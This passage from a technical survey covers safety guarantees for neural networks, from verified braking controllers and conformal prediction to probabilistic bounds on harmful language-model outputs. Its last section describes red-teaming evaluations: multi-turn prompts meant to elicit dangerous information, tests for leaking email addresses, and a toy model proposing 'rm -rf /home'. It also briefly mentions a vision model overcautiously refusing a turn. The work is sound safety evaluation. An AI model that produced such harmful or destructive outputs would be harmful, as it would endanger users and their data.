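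Interval arithmetic with careful rounding provably covers the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision and adds in the same order as the network. If the order can vary, there is no such guarantee, and finding the order that gives the most extreme result is probably NP-hard. A carmaker would therefore benefit from fixing both the precision and the order of operations before asking for a proof.

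Another approach is to verify the program that runs on the chip instead of the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies tools that do this, but the tools do not yet scale well to large networks. For a network that nobody has sabotaged, it may be enough to prove the property with a margin larger than a separately established bound on the rounding error.

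Rounding also makes it harder to separate proofs from counterexamples. One of the contest's additional benchmarks has 50 tasks about adaptive cruise control. The winner proved 34 of them, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so at least one task has both a "proof" and a counterexample. The likely reason is a new rule for counterexamples whose output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed. They earn full points but do not count against another tool's proof.

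### From one image to a whole drive

The proofs so far cover a single pass through the network. A verifier could follow a car's possible states step by step, but errors in the bounds accumulate, and the proof ends when the calculation stops. A barrier function avoids both problems. It gives each state a number B such that

1. B < 0 in every starting state;
2. B ≥ 0 in every state that breaks the rule;
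3. if B < 0 now, then B < 0 one step later.

It follows by induction that B stays negative forever, so the system never breaks the rule.

For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v with gap d, one can use

B = 5 + v²/16 − d,

which is the required gap plus the braking distance, minus the actual gap. Suppose that the car decides ten times a second whether to hold its speed or brake at 8 m/s², and ignore the half-second delay. Braking reduces the gap and the remaining braking distance equally, so B does not change. Holding speed for one step raises B by 0.1v. If the controller holds speed only while B < −0.1v and otherwise brakes, condition 3 is true and the 5-metre rule holds for drives of any length. If the camera network can overestimate the gap by up to e metres, the controller must first subtract e from the estimate.

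Engineers can rarely write down such a function for a more complicated system, so they train a network to represent it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual loop. A learner fits B to sampled states, with a loss that penalizes violations of the conditions. A verifier then looks for any state that still violates them. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the samples and trains again. If it proves that none exists, B is a valid certificate. The approach is promising because checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one, as Giacobbe observes in *Neural certificates* (2025).

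The same loop can produce a Lyapunov function, which is zero at a target state and positive elsewhere, and which decreases at every step. Such a function shows that the system settles at the target, so it helps with liveness requirements, whereas a barrier function proves safety.

The contest includes both types of certificate, for small systems. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 tasks on learned safety certificates, proving half and refuting the rest. It also settled the 80 drone stability tasks (last row of the table above), where only one other tool proved any. But those tasks use a small ReLU network to approximate the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to that approximation rather than to the drone itself. Any proof of condition 3 needs a model of how the system moves. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* notes that there has been little work on making certificates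 reliable when that model is unknown.

Checking the conditions over the whole state space also takes a lot of computation as the system grows. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) instead check the certificate while the system runs, for only the states it could reach in the near future. This takes far less computation, but the assurance covers only that period, and the car needs a safe fallback in case a check fails.

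Barrier functions and lists of multipliers are examples of what *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) calls certifiable machine learning, in which an AI system produces a result with a certificate that others can verify. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed the same pattern, since an AI model discovered the algorithm and Lean checked the proof. Somebody still has to confirm that the checked statement is the intended one. Szeider did this for OpenAI's version and found that the Lean statement was correct but gave a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. Confirming the statement is harder for a car because it includes a model of the road.

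### Regions that are too small, environments that are too large

A worst-case guarantee needs no probability distribution over inputs, which is a considerable advantage when nobody knows how often each situation occurs. It also covers adversaries. If one image in a billion within the region fools the detector, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker will look for exactly that image. (Randomized smoothing, which averages a network's answers over noisy copies of an image, also protects against attackers, but its certificates hold only with a stated confidence.)

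This protection does not cover inputs outside the region. A sticker on a traffic sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the altered image lies outside any region that allows only small changes to each pixel. Most ordinary differences between two photographs of a pedestrian, such as a step to the left, also change some pixels too much to stay within such a region.

Some benchmarks use regions with more physical meaning, but these can be tiny. One set of indoor tasks allows camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 20 m/s travels in half a microsecond. The region contains every image whose pixels all stay within the ranges this movement produces, so it also includes many images that no camera position would give.

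The generated vehicle images in the table come closer to what the braking car needs. One network draws an image of a vehicle from five inputs, the vehicle's distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and another estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network, so it can check the estimate for every image the first network draws within a range of distances. The winner found counterexamples for 12 of the 21 tasks and proofs for 8. The proofs cover only scenes that the first network can draw, at a resolution of at most 64 by 64 pixels.

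Environment models for whole cars tend to have the opposite fault. If the model allows an obstacle to appear at any distance, every car violates the 5-metre rule, including a parked one. The verifier then gives the same answer for the best car and the worst, and an engineer learns nothing from it. To get a useful answer, the engineer has to exclude something, for example by assuming that no obstacle first appears closer than D metres. By the earlier braking calculation, a car that detects the obstacle at once then obeys the rule if

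0.5v + v²/16 + 5 < D.

The car's maximum allowed speed is just under 20 m/s if D is 40 metres, 12 m/s (43 km/h) if D is 20 metres, and about 5.8 m/s (21 km/h) if D is 10 metres.

Suppose the engineer chooses 20 metres, and a child steps out 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s. The proof is still correct but doesn't apply, because its assumption is false. A bound on impact speed for each distance would still apply. The car covers 6 metres before the brakes take hold and has 2 metres left to slow down, so the impact speed is at most √(12² − 2 × 8 × 2) ≈ 10.6 m/s.

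With a smaller D, the assumption holds on more roads, but the car has to drive more slowly on all of them. To choose D sensibly, the engineer needs to know how often obstacles appear at each distance, which a worst-case model doesn't include.

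## Probabilistic guarantees: what the probability is a probability of

An engineer who knew how often obstacles appear at each distance could replace the fixed limit D with a claim such as "the car is safe with probability 99 per cent", where "safe" means obeying the 5-metre rule. The claim is ambiguous until the engineer says which of four possible sources the probability comes from.

| Source of the probability | What "safe with probability 99 per cent" means |
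|---|---|
| The draw of the input | The car is safe in 99 of every 100 approaches it meets. |
| The system's own randomness | If exactly the same approach happened 100 times, the car would be safe in about 99 of them. |
| The draw of the test sample | If the car were unsafe, at most 1 in 100 such test campaigns would pass it. |
| A reasoner's uncertainty | On the available evidence, an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the design is safe. |

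A detector with fixed weights gives the same answer for the same image, so rerunning it doesn't reduce failures when the randomness is in the input. If the failures came from random choices inside the software, a majority vote over three independent runs would cut a failure rate of 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

The assessor's uncertainty also has a different effect across a fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each make one approach. If each approach independently has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the rule, about ten cars will break it. If the 1 per cent is the assessor's belief that all the cars share a design flaw that makes them break the rule, either all 1,000 will break it or none will, although the expected number is still ten.

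The probability that comes from the test sample is the confidence in the result, not the rate at which the car fails. For example, a test campaign could show with 99 per cent confidence that the car is safe in at least 60 per cent of approaches.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine three of these sources in one guarantee. They record how often a system misjudges its state by various amounts and compute a confidence interval for each frequency. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success over all frequencies within the intervals. That probability is over runs of the system, and the confidence in the intervals is over the recorded data. For a new environment, they add a Bayesian probability (a degree of belief, updated by data) that its frequencies also lie within the intervals.

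In one simulation, an agent had to reach a goal whose position it could only estimate. The model checker guaranteed success in at least 58 per cent of runs, and the agent succeeded in all of them. On fresh data from the same environment, the Bayesian probability that the model fits was between 65 and 78 per cent. It was zero in ten environments with biased estimates, where the agent succeeded in about half the runs at best. This probability is a median over the system's states, which Peper and colleagues prefer to a minimum because states with little data would lower the minimum. The model could fit badly in almost half the states without changing the median, so 78 per cent is not the probability that the whole model fits.

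### From test results to a failure rate

Let p be the probability that the car fails in an approach drawn at random from those it will meet. If the tests are independent draws from the same distribution, the car passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a car that fails at least once in 1,000 approaches on average, this is at most 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent once

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2.

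After 2,995 tests without a failure, the tester can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the number of tests needed is roughly 3/p, so claiming that p is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests. At twenty seconds per approach, 2,995 tests take about 17 hours and 3 million take almost two years of continuous testing.

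The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this to tests with failures. After k failures in n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5 per cent:

Σ (n choose i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k.

Software usually computes the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure probability as the 95 per cent point of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, where k is the number of failures in n tests. One failure in 3,000 tests gives a bound of about 1.6 in 1,000. To claim a bound of 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 4,740 tests if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail.

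Such results have the same "probably approximately correct" (PAC) form as the learning guarantees described earlier. If U is the upper bound that the tests produce, then

Pr over test samples [ Pr over future inputs (failure) ≤ U ] ≥ 0.95.

The outer probability describes the testing procedure, and it can mislead anyone who applies it to a car chosen because it passed. Suppose a company tests twenty versions of its software, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and releases one that passes all 2,995 tests. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent.

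The calculation also assumes independent tests, but failures often come in clusters, for example when low sun dazzles the camera for several minutes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this by giving a test that follows a failure its own probability of failing. If that probability is 90 per cent and the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, failures come in runs of ten on average, and a new run starts about once in 10,000 tests. The tester then needs about 30,000 tests without a failure instead of 3,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that tests support a claim only about the version of the software that was tested, so the count of failure-free tests must restart after the network is retrained.

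In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues consider it infeasible to drive enough miles to show that accidents are very rare, so they propose adding evidence from before the road tests. In their approach, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief and uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with it.

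Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to be 95 per cent sure that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90 per cent on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the rest just above 1 in 1,000. The assessor then needs n tests without a failure such that

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ) ≥ 0.95,

which works out at 830. An assessor who starts only 50 per cent sure needs about 3,270, more than the calculation without a prior. The result is a degree of belief, and it depends heavily on whether the initial 90 per cent was justified.

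### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around a model's output. To calibrate the braking car's distance network, engineers could record 99 approaches at up to 20 m/s and take from each the first frame in which the obstacle is at most 42 metres away. In this example, each frame's score is the overestimate d̂ − d. For 90 per cent coverage, the threshold q is the 90th smallest score. In general, for n scores and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

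The method assumes that the next approach is exchangeable with the 99 recorded ones, which means that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is at most q with probability 90 per cent.

Suppose q is 7 metres. An overestimate of at most 7 metres in the chosen frame gives d̂ ≤ 49, which by the earlier calculation triggers the brakes in time. The 5-metre rule therefore holds with a probability of at least 90 per cent, regardless of how the network computes its estimates. For a classifier, the same procedure produces a set of labels that includes the correct label with the chosen probability.

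This 90 per cent is marginal coverage, an average over both the calibration sample and the next input, so an unlucky calibration sample gives lower coverage. With 99 calibration frames, coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, warn that a user who asks for 90 per cent may get closer to 85.

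Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured the effect on photographs, drawing 1,000 calibration images in each of 1,000 trials. Coverage averaged 90.1 per cent, but it reached 90 per cent in only 54.7 per cent of trials. With a higher threshold, which they derive from the same binomial calculation as the Clopper–Pearson bound, coverage reached 90 per cent in 90.4 per cent of trials. The average set of labels grew from 1.8 labels to 2.0. This stronger, PAC-style guarantee requires more data when the target is high. For 99.9 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, it needs at least 2,995 calibration scores, the same as the number of failure-free tests above and for the same reason.

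### Ninety per cent overall, fifty per cent in fog

A network can do badly on one group of inputs even when its 90 per cent figure is perfectly calibrated. If one approach in ten takes place in fog, for example, the figure would still be correct if the network failed on every foggy approach and succeeded on all the others.

| Weather | Approaches | Overestimate at most q | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
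| Clear | 900 | 850 | 94.4% |
| Fog | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The 90 per cent claim is correct, but it is the wrong figure for a driver who sees fog, and the conformal calculation alone gives no way to find the right one. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that conformal coverage is not a degree of belief that one can update on new information.

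The problem also occurs in practice. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, forecast quality scores for 50 AI agents with intervals meant to cover 80 per cent of outcomes. For the 15 agents with the most volatile scores, coverage averaged 64.6 per cent. Calibrating these agents separately raised it to 80.4 per cent and made their intervals 22 per cent wider. (Their figures don't quite fit together. An overall average of 80.4 per cent before the correction would require about 87 per cent for the stable agents, but they report 80.)

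Ideally, a method would guarantee conditional coverage, which means at least 90 per cent coverage for each individual input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates an earlier proof that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution. When every exact input has probability zero, a method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. The calibration sample almost never contains the exact image the car is about to see, so the method cannot rule out an enormous error by the network on that image.

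A weaker requirement is 90 per cent coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all approaches. Engineers can meet it by demanding 99 per cent coverage overall, because even if all the misses happened in one of these groups, say the foggy approaches, they would affect at most a tenth of it. This crude solution makes the intervals very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better.

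The result applies when the guarantee has to cover all such groups at once. If engineers specify fog as a group in advance, they can calibrate on 99 foggy frames and get a 90 per cent guarantee for foggy frames. It is difficult to identify the groups that matter and to collect enough frames for combinations such as fog at night on a wet road.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the defence against attackers mentioned earlier, turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the label that f gives most often when random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each pixel value. Suppose f gives the most common label with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that g then gives the same label to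 every image less than a distance R from x, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The simplest choice for p_B is 1 − p_A, which gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.977, the radius R is about 1. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, that covers changing one value from 0 to 1, or a hundred values by 0.1 each.

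To prove the result for two labels, Cohen and colleagues find the classifier with the required p_A at x whose probability of giving the original label falls most when an attacker shifts the image by δ. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to δ, and after the shift it gives the original label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). Every other classifier with the same p_A gives that label with at least this probability, which exceeds one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without further knowledge of f.

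Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the certifying program estimates a lower bound from random samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and 99.9 per cent confidence. Even if f gives all the copies the same label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

Smoothing therefore gives a guarantee that is worst-case over changes to the image and probabilistic over the noise. It assumes no distribution over images, so the chance of a false certificate is at most 1 in 1,000 for any image. Because an attacker cannot choose the noise, this bound holds even for an image the attacker chose.

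The car would also have to sample noisy copies of each image while driving, because it can only estimate g's output. In the 2019 experiments, classifying one image with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, longer than the 0.1 seconds between the car's frames, and certifying a radius took 110 seconds. Hardware has improved since, but *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still names computing time as the method's main weakness. When neither label is clearly ahead, the program abstains, and an attacker can cause this with a change just inside the radius. More noise gives a larger radius but obscures the image. In the 2019 tests, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 67 to 44 per cent.

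### Why accept less than certainty

Test-based bounds, conformal prediction and smoothing all need only the network's outputs, so a network with billions of weights is no harder to certify than a small one, except that it takes longer to run. With worst-case verifiers, even small transformers can be hard to certify, as the 2026 contest showed.

Probabilities are also useful when no set describes the environment well. The worst-case model left out the child who steps out 8 metres ahead, but with a distribution the engineer can include this event and weight it by its probability. Suppose obstacles first appear within 40 metres in 1 of every 1,000 approaches, and within 20 metres in 1 of every 100,000. A car that detects them at once obeys the 5-metre rule in 99.9 per cent of approaches at just under 20 m/s, and in 99.999 per cent at just under 12 m/s. The engineer can then choose a speed by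 weighing a slower journey against a hundredfold reduction in failures, which is more sensible than picking D by intuition.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing work cannot achieve provable guarantees for such systems, and that researchers should aim for provable statistical guarantees. This seems too strong for small networks with precise specifications, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance, but fair for a whole car in traffic.

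### Attackers, rare disasters and changing roads

A failure rate over randomly drawn inputs gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses the inputs. Randomized smoothing does give a guarantee, but only for changes within the certified radius, because its probability is over noise that the defender draws.

An average can also hide rare but severe collisions. Suppose one car hits obstacles at 1 m/s in 1 per cent of approaches, and another hits them at 20 m/s in 0.05 per cent. Both have an average impact speed of 0.01 m/s over all approaches, but each of the second car's collisions has 400 times the energy. Engineers can therefore bound the probability of severe impacts separately, though rarer events require more tests. Even a low bound may allow many accidents in a large fleet. If the bound is 1 failure per million approaches, a fleet that makes ten million approaches a day could average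 ten failures a day.

In practice, the most damaging objection is probably that distributions change. In the fog example, suppose the car moves to a valley where 60 per cent of approaches are in fog. The network, its threshold and its coverage in each kind of weather stay the same, but overall coverage falls from 90 to 68 per cent. Long and colleagues calibrated a classifier on clean photographs for 90 per cent coverage and then added random noise to the test images. Coverage was 87 per cent at the mildest of five noise levels and 50 per cent at the most severe.

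Using the guarantee can itself cause distribution shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers robots that use conformal margins to keep apart. Updating the margins changes how the robots move, so the old prediction errors may no longer represent the new ones. Likewise, a car that brakes earlier because of its calibrated margin will encounter obstacles at different speeds and distances than in the calibration data.

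### Guarantees over a set of distributions

One reply is to require the guarantee to hold for every distribution close to the calibration distribution. The guarantee is then worst-case over distributions and probabilistic within each. The simplest measure of closeness is total variation distance, the smallest share of cases one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most ρ, coverage is at least 1 − α − ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this bound for a method that decides when to stop a solver.

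For the foggy valley, ρ is 0.5 because half the approaches change from clear to foggy. The guaranteed coverage is therefore 40 per cent, below the actual 68 per cent. To keep a 90 per cent guarantee, the engineer has to calibrate for 90 per cent plus ρ, which is impossible once ρ reaches 10 per cent.

Real shifts can be far larger than that. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study on COVID-19, reports that on the tasks with catastrophic failures, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. Total variation is at least as large as this gap, so for a 90 per cent target the bound would guarantee at most 22 per cent coverage, and nothing on the worst tasks.

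Gradual changes are easier to handle. If haze adds at most η metres to each overestimate, the engineer can add η to the threshold. The braking car has 1 metre to spare, since its threshold is 7 metres and the controller tolerates 8.

Long and colleagues combine the two corrections, allowing a share ρ of the scores to change arbitrarily and the rest to change by at most η. With small allowances for both, their method kept its PAC-style guarantee under noise, motion blur and fog at the two mildest levels of each, but not at the severe levels. Under the mildest blur, the typical prediction set had 6.8 labels, against 2.5 for a version that guarantees coverage only on average over calibration samples. Long and colleagues chose the allowances so that this weaker version reached its target at the mildest level. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an engineer could have guessed suitable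 values in advance.

η is also hard to measure on a new road, because computing the scores requires the true distances. Engineers could instead measure how much the images change, but they would then need a bound on how much the network's output can change in response. According to *CalPro* (2026), which predicts protein structures, the usual bounds of this kind are vacuous for deep networks. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026), Siahkali, Verma and Gupta calibrate on new images that the classifier itself has labelled. They derive a lower bound on coverage from the size of the shift and the classifier's loss on the old data. In their experiments, the method reduced the loss of coverage, but the prediction sets were again larger.

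Adaptive conformal inference makes no attempt to bound the shift in advance. After each prediction, it updates the permitted miss rate by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. Each miss lowers the permitted rate and so widens the next interval. When the developer of one AI agent released an update, Gao and colleagues found that the intervals widened by 35 per cent within six hours and narrowed again over the next two days. Coverage converges to the target in the long run if the shift is bounded. This suits forecasts that people can check within hours, but a braking car would need a series of late reports, some of them collisions, before its margin grew.

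## Guarantees for language models

We can check whether the braking car obeyed the 5-metre rule by measuring a distance, but we have no instrument for measuring whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. A language model can also receive any text as input, and its output is random.

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The response ends when the program draws a special end token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens at each step. The response is a trace, so it either satisfies a Boolean specification or violates it.

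A worst-case guarantee over all prompts is out of reach for now. The winner of the 2026 verification contest ran out of time on many transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and popular language models have billions. A worst-case guarantee over all responses usually fails even for a single prompt, because the model gives every token some probability, so every possible response has a small chance of appearing. (Some sampling rules discard unlikely tokens, which rules out some responses entirely.)

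The remaining task is to bound the probability of an acceptable response, which depends on how the prompt and the tokens are drawn. Nobody knows the true distribution of prompts. But the model computes the token probabilities, so for a given prompt an engineer can use them to prove bounds on the probability of an acceptable response instead of estimating it from samples.

### Sampling prompts with Lumos

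*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a programming language for describing prompt distributions. A Lumos program starts from a graph whose nodes hold pieces of prompts. In each run, it draws some nodes at random, fits them into a template and sends the prompt to the model. It then calls a judge, an external program that returns 1 if the response is acceptable and 0 if not. After n runs, Lumos computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an acceptable response.

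One program uses a graph whose nodes are questions that try to elicit dangerous information and whose links join questions with similar meanings. Each run follows a random path through three questions and asks them in a single conversation. The conversation passes only if the judge approves all three replies. Another program sends two prompts that differ only in the gender of an engineer and has the judge compare the responses, so it tests a two-run property similar to individual fairness.

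The interval is valid only if the runs are independent and identically distributed. If the judge is a language model, it must start a new session for each run and must not be updated until all the runs are finished. Its verdicts can be random, as long as the same input always gives the same probability for each verdict. Steps within a run can depend on each other, so a program can choose its second question based on the first reply.

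In a driving case study, Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. Lumos generated the contents of each scene, such as a barrier and heavy rain, and a simulator drew the picture. Because the scene's contents determined the correct answer, the judge only had to compare the model's answer with it. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the probability of a correct answer, each based on 200 samples.

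| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? (always yes) | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? (yes if there is a barrier) | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? (always no) | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Chaudhary and colleagues highlight Qwen2-VL's answers about right turns in rain as a critical safety failure. But in their example, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor, which is overcautious rather than dangerous. LLaVA's answers about braking in clear weather seem more worrying, because in one case it said the road was clear when a barrier was directly ahead.

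A model can also score 100 per cent on the turning test without being useful, by answering "yes" to everything. The intervals apply only to simulated scenes drawn with the frequencies that the programmer chose.

### Exploring the responses to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a fixed prompt satisfies a constraint. The program builds a tree in which each node is a partial or complete response, and it repeatedly picks the most probable unprocessed node. If the response is unfinished, the program runs the model once and adds a child for each possible next token. If the response is complete, the program checks it against the constraint.

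The lower bound on P is the total probability of the complete responses that passed the check. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed. P lies between these bounds no matter when the program stops, because unexplored responses count as failures in the lower bound and as successes in the upper bound. BEAVER stops once no remaining node has a probability above a chosen tolerance.

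In a toy example from Suresh and colleagues, a user asks for a command that lists all files in a directory, including hidden ones. The constraint forbids `rm` (which deletes files), `chmod` (which changes permissions) and any access to the password file. The tolerance is 0.08.

| Node | Probability | Result | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1.00 | adds `cat` 0.05, `chmod` 0.05, `echo` 0.15, `ls` 0.60, `rm` 0.12, end 0.03 | 0–1 |
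| `ls` | 0.60 | adds `-la` 0.36, end 0.18, `-R` 0.06 | 0–1 |
| `ls -la` | 0.36 | adds end 0.30, `.` 0.06 | 0–1 |
| `ls -la`, end | 0.30 | passes | 0.30–1 |
| `ls`, end | 0.18 | passes | 0.48–1 |
| `echo` | 0.15 | adds `~` 0.10, end 0.05 | 0.48–1 |
| `rm` | 0.12 | adds `-rf` 0.10, end 0.02 | 0.48–1 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | adds end 0.10 | 0.48–1 |
| `rm -rf` | 0.10 | adds `/home` 0.09, end 0.01 | 0.48–1 |
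| `echo ~`, end | 0.10 | passes | 0.58–1 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | adds end 0.09 | 0.58–1 |
| `rm -rf /home`, end | 0.09 | fails | 0.58–0.91 |

The search wasted three of its eight model runs on commands that begin with `rm`, which had already broken the rule. Because the rule is a safety property, BEAVER can instead check unfinished responses and reject `rm` and `chmod` as soon as they appear, which lowers the upper bound to 0.83. Suresh and colleagues call a prompt risky if the upper bound is below 0.9, safe if the lower bound is above 0.9, and open otherwise. The early check therefore changes this prompt from open to risky.

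The original version of BEAVER required the constraint to be a safety property. A rule that the response must be a date such as 2024-10-15 does not qualify, because "2024" alone breaks the rule but can still become a valid date. An engineer can make the rule qualify by also accepting any prefix of a valid date. A 2026 revision accepts any constraint that a program can decide for complete responses, and checks partial responses only as a shortcut.

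### How tight the bounds are

Random sampling can also produce bounds that hold with certainty if the program adds up the known probabilities of the distinct responses it draws, but it often redraws likely responses, which add nothing to the total. Suresh and colleagues compared this method with BEAVER on 100 algebra word problems, allowing 100 runs of the model per problem. For Qwen2.5-14B, BEAVER bounded the average probability of a correct answer between 39.5 and 43.9 per cent, while sampling bounded it between 35.6 and 70.4 per cent. In a test of whether models reveal email addresses from the Enron corpus, BEAVER needed 15 to 26 runs per prompt and sampling needed 236 to 264.

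BEAVER provably needs no more runs to reach the tolerance than any other method that expands one node per run. However, the tolerance limits the probability of each remaining node, but not their total probability. In the toy example, no remaining node has a probability above 0.06, yet together they leave a gap of 0.33 between the bounds.

The gap is a bigger problem for ordinary prose, where the same answer can take many forms. Suresh and colleagues tested models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. They sampled chains and then bounded the answer that follows each one. One model decided to refuse a request for toxic text in 301 of its chains, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe after only one of them. A refusal can be phrased in many ways, most of them too unlikely to explore.

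More computation narrows the gap, but slowly. On a code-writing task, cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the average gap for Qwen3-4B from 0.39 to 0.15 and took 28 times as many runs. The responses were at most 32 tokens long, about two or three lines of code.

### From one prompt to many

To cover more than one prompt, Suresh and colleagues drew 300 prompts from a distribution of attempts to elicit insecure code. BEAVER classed 103 of them as risky for Qwen3-4B, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 29 to 40 per cent for the share of the distribution that BEAVER would class as risky. The share that is actually risky could be higher, because BEAVER left another 143 prompts undecided and any of those could be risky too.

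Chaudhary and colleagues instead ran BEAVER inside a Lumos program and averaged its bounds over 50 prompts, allowing for sampling error. Over ten such tests, the interval for the probability that Qwen3-4B would reveal a private email address averaged 24 to 48 per cent. But when they drew one ordinary response per prompt, the interval was 1 to 6 per cent.

If both results described the same way of drawing tokens, they should overlap, because the average probability of a safe response equals the probability that a randomly drawn response is safe. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that the second figure used the model's default sampling settings, while BEAVER's covered all possible responses. People who use the default settings should therefore rely on the higher figure. A bound on P applies only to the sampling settings used to compute it.

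### Searching for harmful responses

Sampling gives little information about responses that almost never occur. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree of possible responses for harmful ones. For a fixed prompt, they compute only a lower bound on the probability that the model's response is harmful.

To guide the search, they collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt from an unrestricted model. They run the model under test on all of them, average its internal activations for each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction v that tends to go with harmful text. Each node y then gets the score

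(b / length of y + Σ cos(v, rₗ(y))) × Pr(y),

where rₗ(y) is the activation at layer l and the sum runs over all layers. A node scores highly if it is probable and its activations point along v. The constant b keeps the search from abandoning beginnings that look harmless at first.

The program uses half its budget to repeatedly expand the highest-scoring node into its K most probable next tokens. An oracle, which can be a word list, a classifier or a person, decides whether each new beginning is harmful. If it is, the program adds its probability to the bound and stops exploring there, since the oracle must also count every continuation as harmful. In the toy example, the first expansion would give a bound of 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 on the probability of a forbidden command. The program uses the other half of its budget to extend promising nodes with the most probable token until the text becomes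 harmful or reaches the length limit.

The bound is sound even if v is a poor guide, because the total probability of the harmful branches the search finds can't exceed that of all harmful responses. This relies on counting each branch only once. The published pseudocode for the second half of the search does not remove a branch after counting it, so a literal implementation could count it twice.

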